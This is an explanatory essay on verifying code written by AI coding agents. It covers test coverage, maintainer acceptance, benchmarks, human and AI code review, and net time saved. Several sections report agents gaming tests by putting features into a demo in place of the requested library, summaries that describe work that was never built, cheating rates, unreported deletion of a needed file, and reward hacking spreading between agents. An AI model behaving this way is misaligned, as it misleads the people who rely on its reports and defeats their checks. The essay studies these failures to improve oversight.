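*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Teams like it because a tool can calculate it automatically and a high figure makes the tests look thorough, but it measures only which code ran. The test that expects €110 may run every line of the discount function, and it would run the same lines if it expected €108 or had no expected value at all.

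*SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example of a test that runs code without showing that it works. GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail, but it chose a case in which every message had already been read, so the function had nothing to do. The test checked that the result was zero and that no message had changed. The researchers then used mutation testing, which means introducing a fault to see whether a test catches it. They replaced the whole function with a line that returns zero, and the test still passed. A case with unread messages would have exposed the replacement.

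Konstantinou and colleagues measured both coverage and fault detection for tests written by models. Tests written after the models saw faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Both groups covered about 97% of lines on average, so someone who looked only at coverage would have seen no difference.

Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If the agent leaves out the rule that discount codes expire, coverage can still be 100%, because there are no expiry lines to count as untested. In *FeatureArc*, about a quarter of the faults that remained after seemingly complete checks had passed were missed cases or partly built features.

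Coverage can still be useful when the existing code is right. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 tests by 11 models. When models wrote tests from correct code to catch bugs that later changes might introduce, some coverage measures helped to show which models' tests were better. Coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. In earlier research on mostly human-written tests, the link between coverage and effectiveness largely disappeared once researchers compared test suites of the same size, but suite size made little difference in the newer study.

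An agent's finished feature belongs in the second category. Whether the code is right is exactly what the owner wants to find out.

### Tests as protection against later breakage

Defenders of self-written tests can reply that the tests are mainly useful for catching *regressions*, which are accidental changes to how the software already behaves. A test that records today's behaviour will fail if a later change alters it, even if the agent that wrote the test didn't perfectly understand what the owner wanted. If the refund code works and has a test, an agent that later adds gift vouchers is less likely to break refunds without anyone noticing.

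This is a strong argument, especially for long runs. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents broke something that had previously worked, usually something they had built themselves, in 23 to 43% of the 20-request series, depending on the model. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request.

Wang and colleagues found regressions less often. Among runs in which the new behaviour passed at every stage, 7% ended with some of it broken. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 23 to 43%, which counts any breakage during a series of 20 requests, even if the agent later repaired it. If the risk were the same for each request, that figure would mean about 1 to 3% per request. A risk that small is easy to miss in a single task, but it adds up over a long run.

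Tests give this protection only if the agent writes proper assertions, keeps the files and runs them again after later changes. A script that only prints values won't fail if a later change breaks the refund code. In *FeatureArc*, the agents' tests rarely rechecked earlier stages, so much of the possible benefit was lost. A harness can fix part of this by running every saved test automatically after each change. It is less clear whether agents would take the failures seriously, given how readily they dismissed failing tests.

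Preserving existing behaviour can also cause problems when that behaviour is wrong. Suppose a customer complains, and the owner asks the agent to apply discount codes before tax. After the change, the old test fails because it still checks for €110. A careful agent will see that the test is out of date and change the expected value to €108, but another might mistake the failure for a regression and restore the old calculation. The owner can prevent this by including the €108 example in the request, which takes one line and doesn't require reading any code.

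## When the tests pass, is the work good enough to accept?

The bookshop's owner could avoid the trouble with self-written tests by asking someone other than the agent to write them. A developer who knows the shop might write an *acceptance test*, which checks that software does what the person commissioning it asked for. The test could order €100 of books, apply a €10 code and expect a total of €108. If the agent's code passes, the shop charges the right amount for that order. The developer could still have good reasons to reject the code. For example, it might calculate the discount separately in five places, so anyone who later changes the tax rule has to find all five.

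### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

SWE-bench Verified grades agents on 500 issues from open-source projects, using tests from those projects that the agents can't see. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept the work that passes. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five AI models wrote for 95 of the issues.

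For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. This matters because reviewers tend to be stricter when they know AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willingly they would accept human and AI changes that had both passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and only 21 rated it higher.

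Reviewers also disagree about what counts as good work. To measure this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got a corrected rate of 50%. This correction reduced the average gap between test scores and acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to about 24. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

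The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones. If they recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, they probably accepted those more readily, which would make the corrected gap too large. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the agents. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so some of that range may be due to personal standards.

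### Why they said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project or didn't solve the issue, faults that users would notice but the tests had missed.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed without solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only quality problems. The main change with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fewer of those quality problems. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

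METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The horizons of newer models may not shrink by the same factor.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. This is a fair defence of the models, but an overnight run is also often a single attempt without human feedback.

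The tasks were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, much less than a long run would produce. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 harder tasks, where the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and also found that automatic scoring overestimated what an agent could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of those tasks, and METR's own staff then reviewed some of the passing work.

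People do accept a lot of agent-written code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing code. Many of the merged pull requests added new warnings from a code-quality checker. The high merge rate doesn't contradict METR's result, because the person using the agent can discard bad work before anyone else sees it and revise the rest. Merging also shows only that someone accepted the code, and the reviewer may have missed a problem or not minded it.

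### Do newer models meet maintainers' standards?

The newest model in METR's study dates from late 2025, and METR doesn't appear to have repeated the study since. The closest later evidence comes from benchmarks that score code against maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed *blockers*, faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality.

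One task asked for a single function that prints every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had classed this problem as a blocker, meaning the work should not be accepted until it was fixed.

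Opus 4.8 led the benchmark in June with 34.3% on its main set of 100 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Those two models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1, so models seem to have improved a lot since June, although the versions aren't strictly comparable.

Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average quality score, not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the headline figure for that version is an average quality score and that Cognition calculates a separate pass rate. The new version also scores solutions by quality, and it gives zero to any with a blocker. Because no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have had no blockers, and the true share is probably higher.

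*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used a similar approach on 100 tasks, with graders based on what would make a maintainer refuse to merge a change. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete work. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its runs.

Pigott chose tasks that current models find difficult, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday work. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Unlike METR's comparison, neither benchmark measures how often maintainers would reject patches that pass a project's ordinary tests. The share they would reject may have fallen since 2025, but we don't know by how much.

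### A perfect score for a library that doesn't work

METR's agents couldn't run the tests that graded them, but in many real projects the agent can run the acceptance tests and keep working until they pass. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines how this affects the finished product.

A team at Microsoft asked two agents to take an interactive data table written for React, a toolkit for making web pages, and rebuild it for another toolkit, Angular. The team asked for a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse, and explicitly ruled out a one-piece demo. The agents had the working original as their specification, so they could look up how any feature should behave. A set of 222 tests compared the new table with the original in a browser.

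Both agents used GitHub's Copilot harness, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the job nine times:

- In three runs, the agent had no access to the tests.
- In three runs, it could run the tests, but the instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.
- In three runs, it could run the tests and the instructions didn't include that warning.

Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

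A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests needed a small demo application that used the library. Agents with access to the tests normally built this demo themselves, and the researchers wrote one afterwards for the libraries that came without it. The researchers then checked whether four features (selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard) really came from the library. Each row of the table covers three runs, or 12 features in total.

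| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features the library lacked or the demo bypassed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
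| GPT-5.5 | Yes, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

Without access, the agents delivered real libraries with 33 to 74 behaviours missing or wrong. They had tested their work, but their tests didn't operate the table in a browser as a user would.

When the agents had access to the tests and used them, they passed at least 221 in each of 11 runs. In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and built a genuine library. But in seven of the 11 runs that used the tests, the agent had written at least one of the four features directly into the demo. The library either lacked that feature or contained a second version that nothing used. A developer who installed the library for its sorting could have found no sorting in it, or only untested sorting code.

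To confirm this, the researchers disabled the resizing code in two libraries whose runs had perfect scores. In one of the Claude runs, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed, as they should. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 29 still passed, because the demo had its own copy of the code. Another GPT-5.5 run put everything in one 1,758-line file and had no library, yet its closing summary listed the table's parts as finished.

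Access to the tests also had a drawback when the library was genuine. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access, but none in the six runs with access. A team that took over a library from a run with access would have had no tests in it to check later changes.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair, a correct library would pass all of them, and the agents didn't exploit a fault in them. They don't settle whether the agents understood that they were leaving out what the user wanted. Some of the agents' reasoning suggests they did, since one planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The closing summaries suggest the opposite, or at least that the agents had lost track of what they had built.

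The study covered only 18 runs of one task, and developers have since released newer versions of both models, so nobody knows how common the problem is. The tests also made the shortcut easy because they accepted any demo the agent supplied. If the researchers had given the agents a finished demo that loads its features from the library, an agent could hardly have passed without a working library. Similarly, if the bookshop's owner wants discounts to work on the website and in a future phone app, tests that only click through the website won't show whether the app could use the same code.

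### Misreading, poor construction and cheating

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Problem | What it looks like in the bookshop | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | The agent thinks discounts apply after tax and builds that | A worked example from the owner |
| Poor construction | Customers pay the right amount, but the calculation exists in five copies | A review of the code |
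| Cheating | The agent gets a pass in a way the task doesn't allow, and discounts don't work | Checks the agent can't influence, and a look at the log |

METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as expected. Under this definition, an agent that misunderstands the tax rule isn't cheating, even if its own tests pass. The definition also doesn't require proof of what the agent intended, which is useful because intentions are much harder to establish than actions.

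The Microsoft experiment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows. The agents didn't exploit a bug, but they ignored a written instruction, and some of their summaries described a library that didn't exist. A user who relied on such a summary would have been misled just as badly whether or not the agent meant well.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

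The differences between the best models are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than METR's and includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team still needed and didn't report it. This is closer to the overstepping that Ji and colleagues measured with vague instructions than to faking a test result.

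Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a long run. If an agent cheated on 4.1% of its tasks and each task carried the same risk, it would have a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks. At 0.8%, the chance would be 15%. Everyday work probably offers fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios designed to detect cheating, so both figures are likely too high.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much cheating can distort a score. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. OpenAI's newer models have some of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests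 an improvement, but the two organisations used different tasks and definitions.

Models from more than one developer have this problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

What agents read while they work also affects whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected.

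This is especially worrying in long runs where many agents share code and notes, as Carlini's sixteen did. A reviewer who rejects a cheat but leaves it in the shared record may give the other agents an example to follow. Vaid's experiments were designed to give agents a chance to cheat, so their rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary projects, but the effect of seeing a cheat was very large.

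### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also reject code that does what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

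In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the request didn't mention. One set of tests needed a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the request, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't requested. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three, so agents often fixed the described fault correctly and still failed.

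Some models passed such tests because they had seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one task, it mentioned an option that the tests required but the request didn't ask for, and it correctly said that the option appeared in a later release of the software. A good new solution can therefore fail a flawed test that a remembered one passes.

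OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict, but some have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. Human reviewers identified tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review.

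The best score on this benchmark had reached 80.3%, so the top model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from weak tests, and others from lucky guesses or memorised solutions. A high score on a flawed benchmark can thus include both errors that raise it and errors that lower it, and these don't necessarily cancel out.

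These audits also affect METR's maintainer study, which assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. But METR hadn't picked the patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid work more often than that. If the maintainers had seen all the failed patches, they would probably have accepted some, and the 24-point gap would be a little smaller. Tests that reject valid work still can't explain why the maintainers refused so many patches that had passed.

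An acceptance test can reject good code if it requires particular function names, or accept a demo in place of a library if it checks only what appears on the screen. For the bookshop's discount codes, the owner can safely test for the exact totals that customers pay, because every correct version must produce them. If the phone app needs to call the discount function by a certain name, the owner can test for that too, as long as the name is in the request to the agent.

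## How much review does agent-written code need, and what do reviewers miss?

The bookshop's owner can write tests only for rules that somebody has thought about. To find the others, a person has to read the agent's code closely enough to notice that it contains a choice.

### Finding a choice that nothing marks

Suppose the shop's developer is reviewing the pull request for discount codes and reaches a line that subtracts the discount after adding tax. The code is valid and passes the agent's tests, and nothing in the change indicates that the discount could also come off before tax. To notice the unflagged decision, the developer has to work out how the line affects a customer's bill and think of the alternative. The developer then has to search the original request and the project's notes for a rule, and ask the owner if there isn't one.

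The refund problem is harder to find because the old code that pays back the list price isn't among the lines the agent changed. To catch it, the reviewer has to think of refunds, open the refund code and work through a discounted order.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that reviewers have to reconstruct an agent's reasoning because tools usually discard it once the change exists. With a colleague's code, the reviewer could ask for the reasoning. Osmani also thinks AI reviewers rarely flag a requirement that nobody wrote down.

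The person who gave the agent its instructions may not be able to explain the code either. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users met more of the requirements but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They also did little better when they had to extend it without the agent. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less, though this may reflect differences between the students as much as the effect of the habit. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a better one wouldn't obviously make people read more of the code.

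### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within twelve months. The company placed no limit on their use of AI tools.

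Output per developer had doubled by the tenth month. The main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI and the rest to changes that affected everyone at the company. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12%, which wasn't statistically significant.

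Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
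| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests a month received no human review as before. Reviewers weren't doing less work, since the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

The available measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. This is evidence that a company can reduce human review without a sudden drop in quality.

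It is much weaker evidence about product decisions. If a change makes a shop overcharge every customer by €2, nobody will undo it until somebody notices. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

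When people did review AI-written pull requests, the time from the first human review to the end was about 20% longer than for others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. (Review times also rose across 718 firms in separate data.) The number of review rounds didn't differ, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review, which never returned to its earlier speed.

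### How developers cut corners

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They said most about reviewing and had found four ways to make it quicker. The table applies each to the discount codes.

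| Shortcut | What it could miss in the bookshop |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan and assume the code follows it | The plan says "apply discount at checkout" and leaves out the tax rule |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The test expects €110 because the agent wrote it |
| Skim the summary, the reasoning and the function names | A function called "calculate_total" looks fine under either rule |
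| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The reviewer doesn't know how the server handles time zones |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. Such agreement is some evidence that the agents understood the request, but both can easily make the same common assumption about a rule the request leaves out.

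One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions relying on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent work freely on demos that nobody would maintain. Both approaches seem sensible, because the amount of review a change needs depends on who will be hurt if it is wrong.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. They rarely watched agents work, partly because they could check the result of a small task soon afterwards. A long run leaves far more to check. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part. A reviewer who reads one file at a time could miss the conflict and approve both versions.

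### Are agents the reason that reviews got weaker?

Agent contributions to a repository may not be the reason its reviews become less thorough. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in how people develop software.

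The clearest change after agents arrived was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested slightly more. Neither finding suggests that they had become lazy, but a longer description helps a reviewer only if it mentions the choices that matter.

This study is more informative about causes than the company's review figures because it has a comparison group. Some of the decline in commented reviews at the company might have happened anyway, but tripling the number of changes with only 50% more reviewers would strain any team. AI use could also have contributed to the wider trend that Awan found, because developers in the comparison group may have used assistants that left no trace in the repository.

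*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects received no review. But in projects where agents could be compared with human authors, the paper's counts show that people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as human ones (about 30% and 31%).

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix or rerun something, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failing check without considering whether the feature is what customers want. The remaining comments weren't all careful reviews either, since the study's classification also includes comments like "thanks" and "done".

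### Agents that review other agents

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should mostly stop reviewing agents' code, because a person reading a change will struggle to find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, and because approval has become a formality. It proposes that an independent agent do the review, with a person stepping in when the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

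Agents have become good at finding ordinary bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in open-source projects, and gave agents the original changes to review. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments, at a cost of about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. The test doesn't measure false alarms, so a team can't use it to estimate how many useless comments it would have to read.

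The agents were worse at finding bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines and took knowledge of the rest of the project to find. This helps explain why detection fell by up to 25.5% on code from a large company, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The bookshop's refund mistake is one of these harder bugs. Agents also sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment, which matters when another agent wrote it.

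A reviewing agent can miss a bug every time if the bug breaks a rule that only insiders know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews of it, the AI questioned whether the data was sorted, then called the code correct.

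An agent reviewer can find a defect and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A team that lets agents approve changes should therefore read the reviews as well as the verdicts.

Developers act on many of the comments that reviewing agents write. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) analysed 54,713 comments from three agents in 341 Python projects. People or agents marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Some comments were marked as resolved without a code change, and many were about documentation or style, so these percentages don't show how many comments correctly identified bugs.

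Most unresolved comments got no reply. In a sample of 470 that did, developers had accepted the suggestion in 114 cases without marking it. The most common reason for rejecting a suggestion was that the agent had questioned a deliberate design decision (112 cases), followed by the agent being wrong (67). For example, an agent reported that an alert stayed on screen too long, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The reviewing agent could not tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. It would have the same difficulty with a choice that another agent made and nobody approved.

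The problem is worse if the reviewer shares the author's assumptions. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The answers don't show whether the agent reviews the code in a fresh conversation or in the one where it wrote the code. Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment suggests this matters, since models found more faults in their own programs when they wrote the tests in a fresh conversation.

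Osmani reports that when an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests, they rarely flagged the same places. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer. Each tool may find real bugs that the others miss, but agreement would also be low if many of the flags were noise, so the low overlap alone doesn't justify paying for four tools.

### What share of faults do people catch?

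Nobody has measured what share of faults professional developers miss when they review agents' code at work. Calculating that share requires a count of the missed faults, which most teams don't keep. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users.

Two published figures don't show what share of bugs human reviewers catch. Yang and colleagues write that people alone caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, but that percentage results from how they built it, using roughly equal numbers of bugs that reviewers found before merging and bugs that people found afterwards. Their estimate that people and agents together would catch 82.1% has the same problem because it adds the agent's catches among the remaining bugs to the 50%. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) cites an older figure from Microsoft that 15% of reviews identify a potential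 defect, but many of the other reviews may have had no defect to find.

The closest measurement comes from a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed short Python tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the researchers arranged for the agent's code to contain a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants had the full list of requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it and question the agent.

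They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed the fault as when they fixed it, so a reviewer's assurance that a change looks fine is weak evidence by itself.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show how much longer reading would help. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the faults and the six beginners resolved 17%, but frequent agent users did no better than people who rarely used agents.

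An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for anyone who reviews agents that usually get things right.

The success rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. If two reviewers miss faults independently, adding the second raises the chance of catching the easiest fault from 75% to 94%, but the hardest only from 8% to 15%. For a hard change, a team would probably gain more by choosing a reviewer who knows that part of the product than by adding a second reviewer.

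Professionals may do better than these participants, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate, but real pull requests are larger and reviewers have other work waiting. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understand its intent and not every detail. Only 26% were very confident that they understand it as well as human-written code. In a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 48% said they always verify AI-written code before committing it, and 38% said they find it harder to review than a colleague's code. Both surveys are self-reported, and the laboratory study is a good reason not to rely on respondents' stated confidence.

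There isn't even a laboratory figure for unflagged decisions. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could compare the code with a written requirement, but a reviewer of the discount codes has no such requirement. Someone who has handled the shop's refunds for years might spot the €20 repayment in seconds, while a contractor could miss it even after spending an hour reading every changed line.

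## How much time do developers save once checking is counted?

*Net time saved* is the time a task would have taken without AI, minus the time people spend instructing the agent and checking and repairing its work. The agent's running time counts only if someone waits for it, so a slow overnight run can still save a lot of human time.

### A worked example

Suppose the bookshop's developer would need 240 minutes to build discount codes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions, 60 on review and 40 on repairs. In one case in five, the result is still unusable after all that, and the developer builds the feature by hand anyway. The expected human time is:

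20 + 60 + 40 + 0.2 × 240 = 168 minutes

The agent saves 72 minutes on average, or 30%. If the review takes 120 minutes instead of 60, the total time rises to 228 minutes and the saving falls to 5%.

For any task, let T be the minutes it takes by hand, let I, R and F be the minutes of instruction, review and fixing, and let p be the chance that someone has to redo it by hand. The share of time saved is then:

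1 − p − (I + R + F) / T

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Change | Expected human time | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 minutes | 30% |
| Review takes 120 minutes | 228 minutes | 5% |
| The developer has to redo 34% of tasks | 202 minutes | 16% |
| The developer recognises unusable work after 20 minutes and doesn't try to repair it | 152 minutes | 37% |
| One task in ten needs four more hours of repair weeks later | 192 minutes | 20% |

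The 34% is Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate on four-hour tasks according to METR's fitted curve. It is probably too high here, because a developer can often rescue a failed attempt. The last row is the hardest to measure, since the repair may happen long after anyone has stopped tracking time, and someone else may do it. R also includes any time a colleague spends reviewing the pull request.

A longer run doesn't necessarily save a larger share of the developer's time. Suppose the agent does a 40-hour job from the same 20 minutes of instructions, and review and repair time grow in proportion to the work. With the same 20% risk of having to start over, the saving is 37.5%, only a little better than for the four-hour task. If that risk rises to 50%, the saving drops to 7.5%. A long run is worthwhile when the work is much quicker to check than to do.

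### METR's 2025 trial

These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers usually decide at random which tasks developers may do with AI, then compare the average times.

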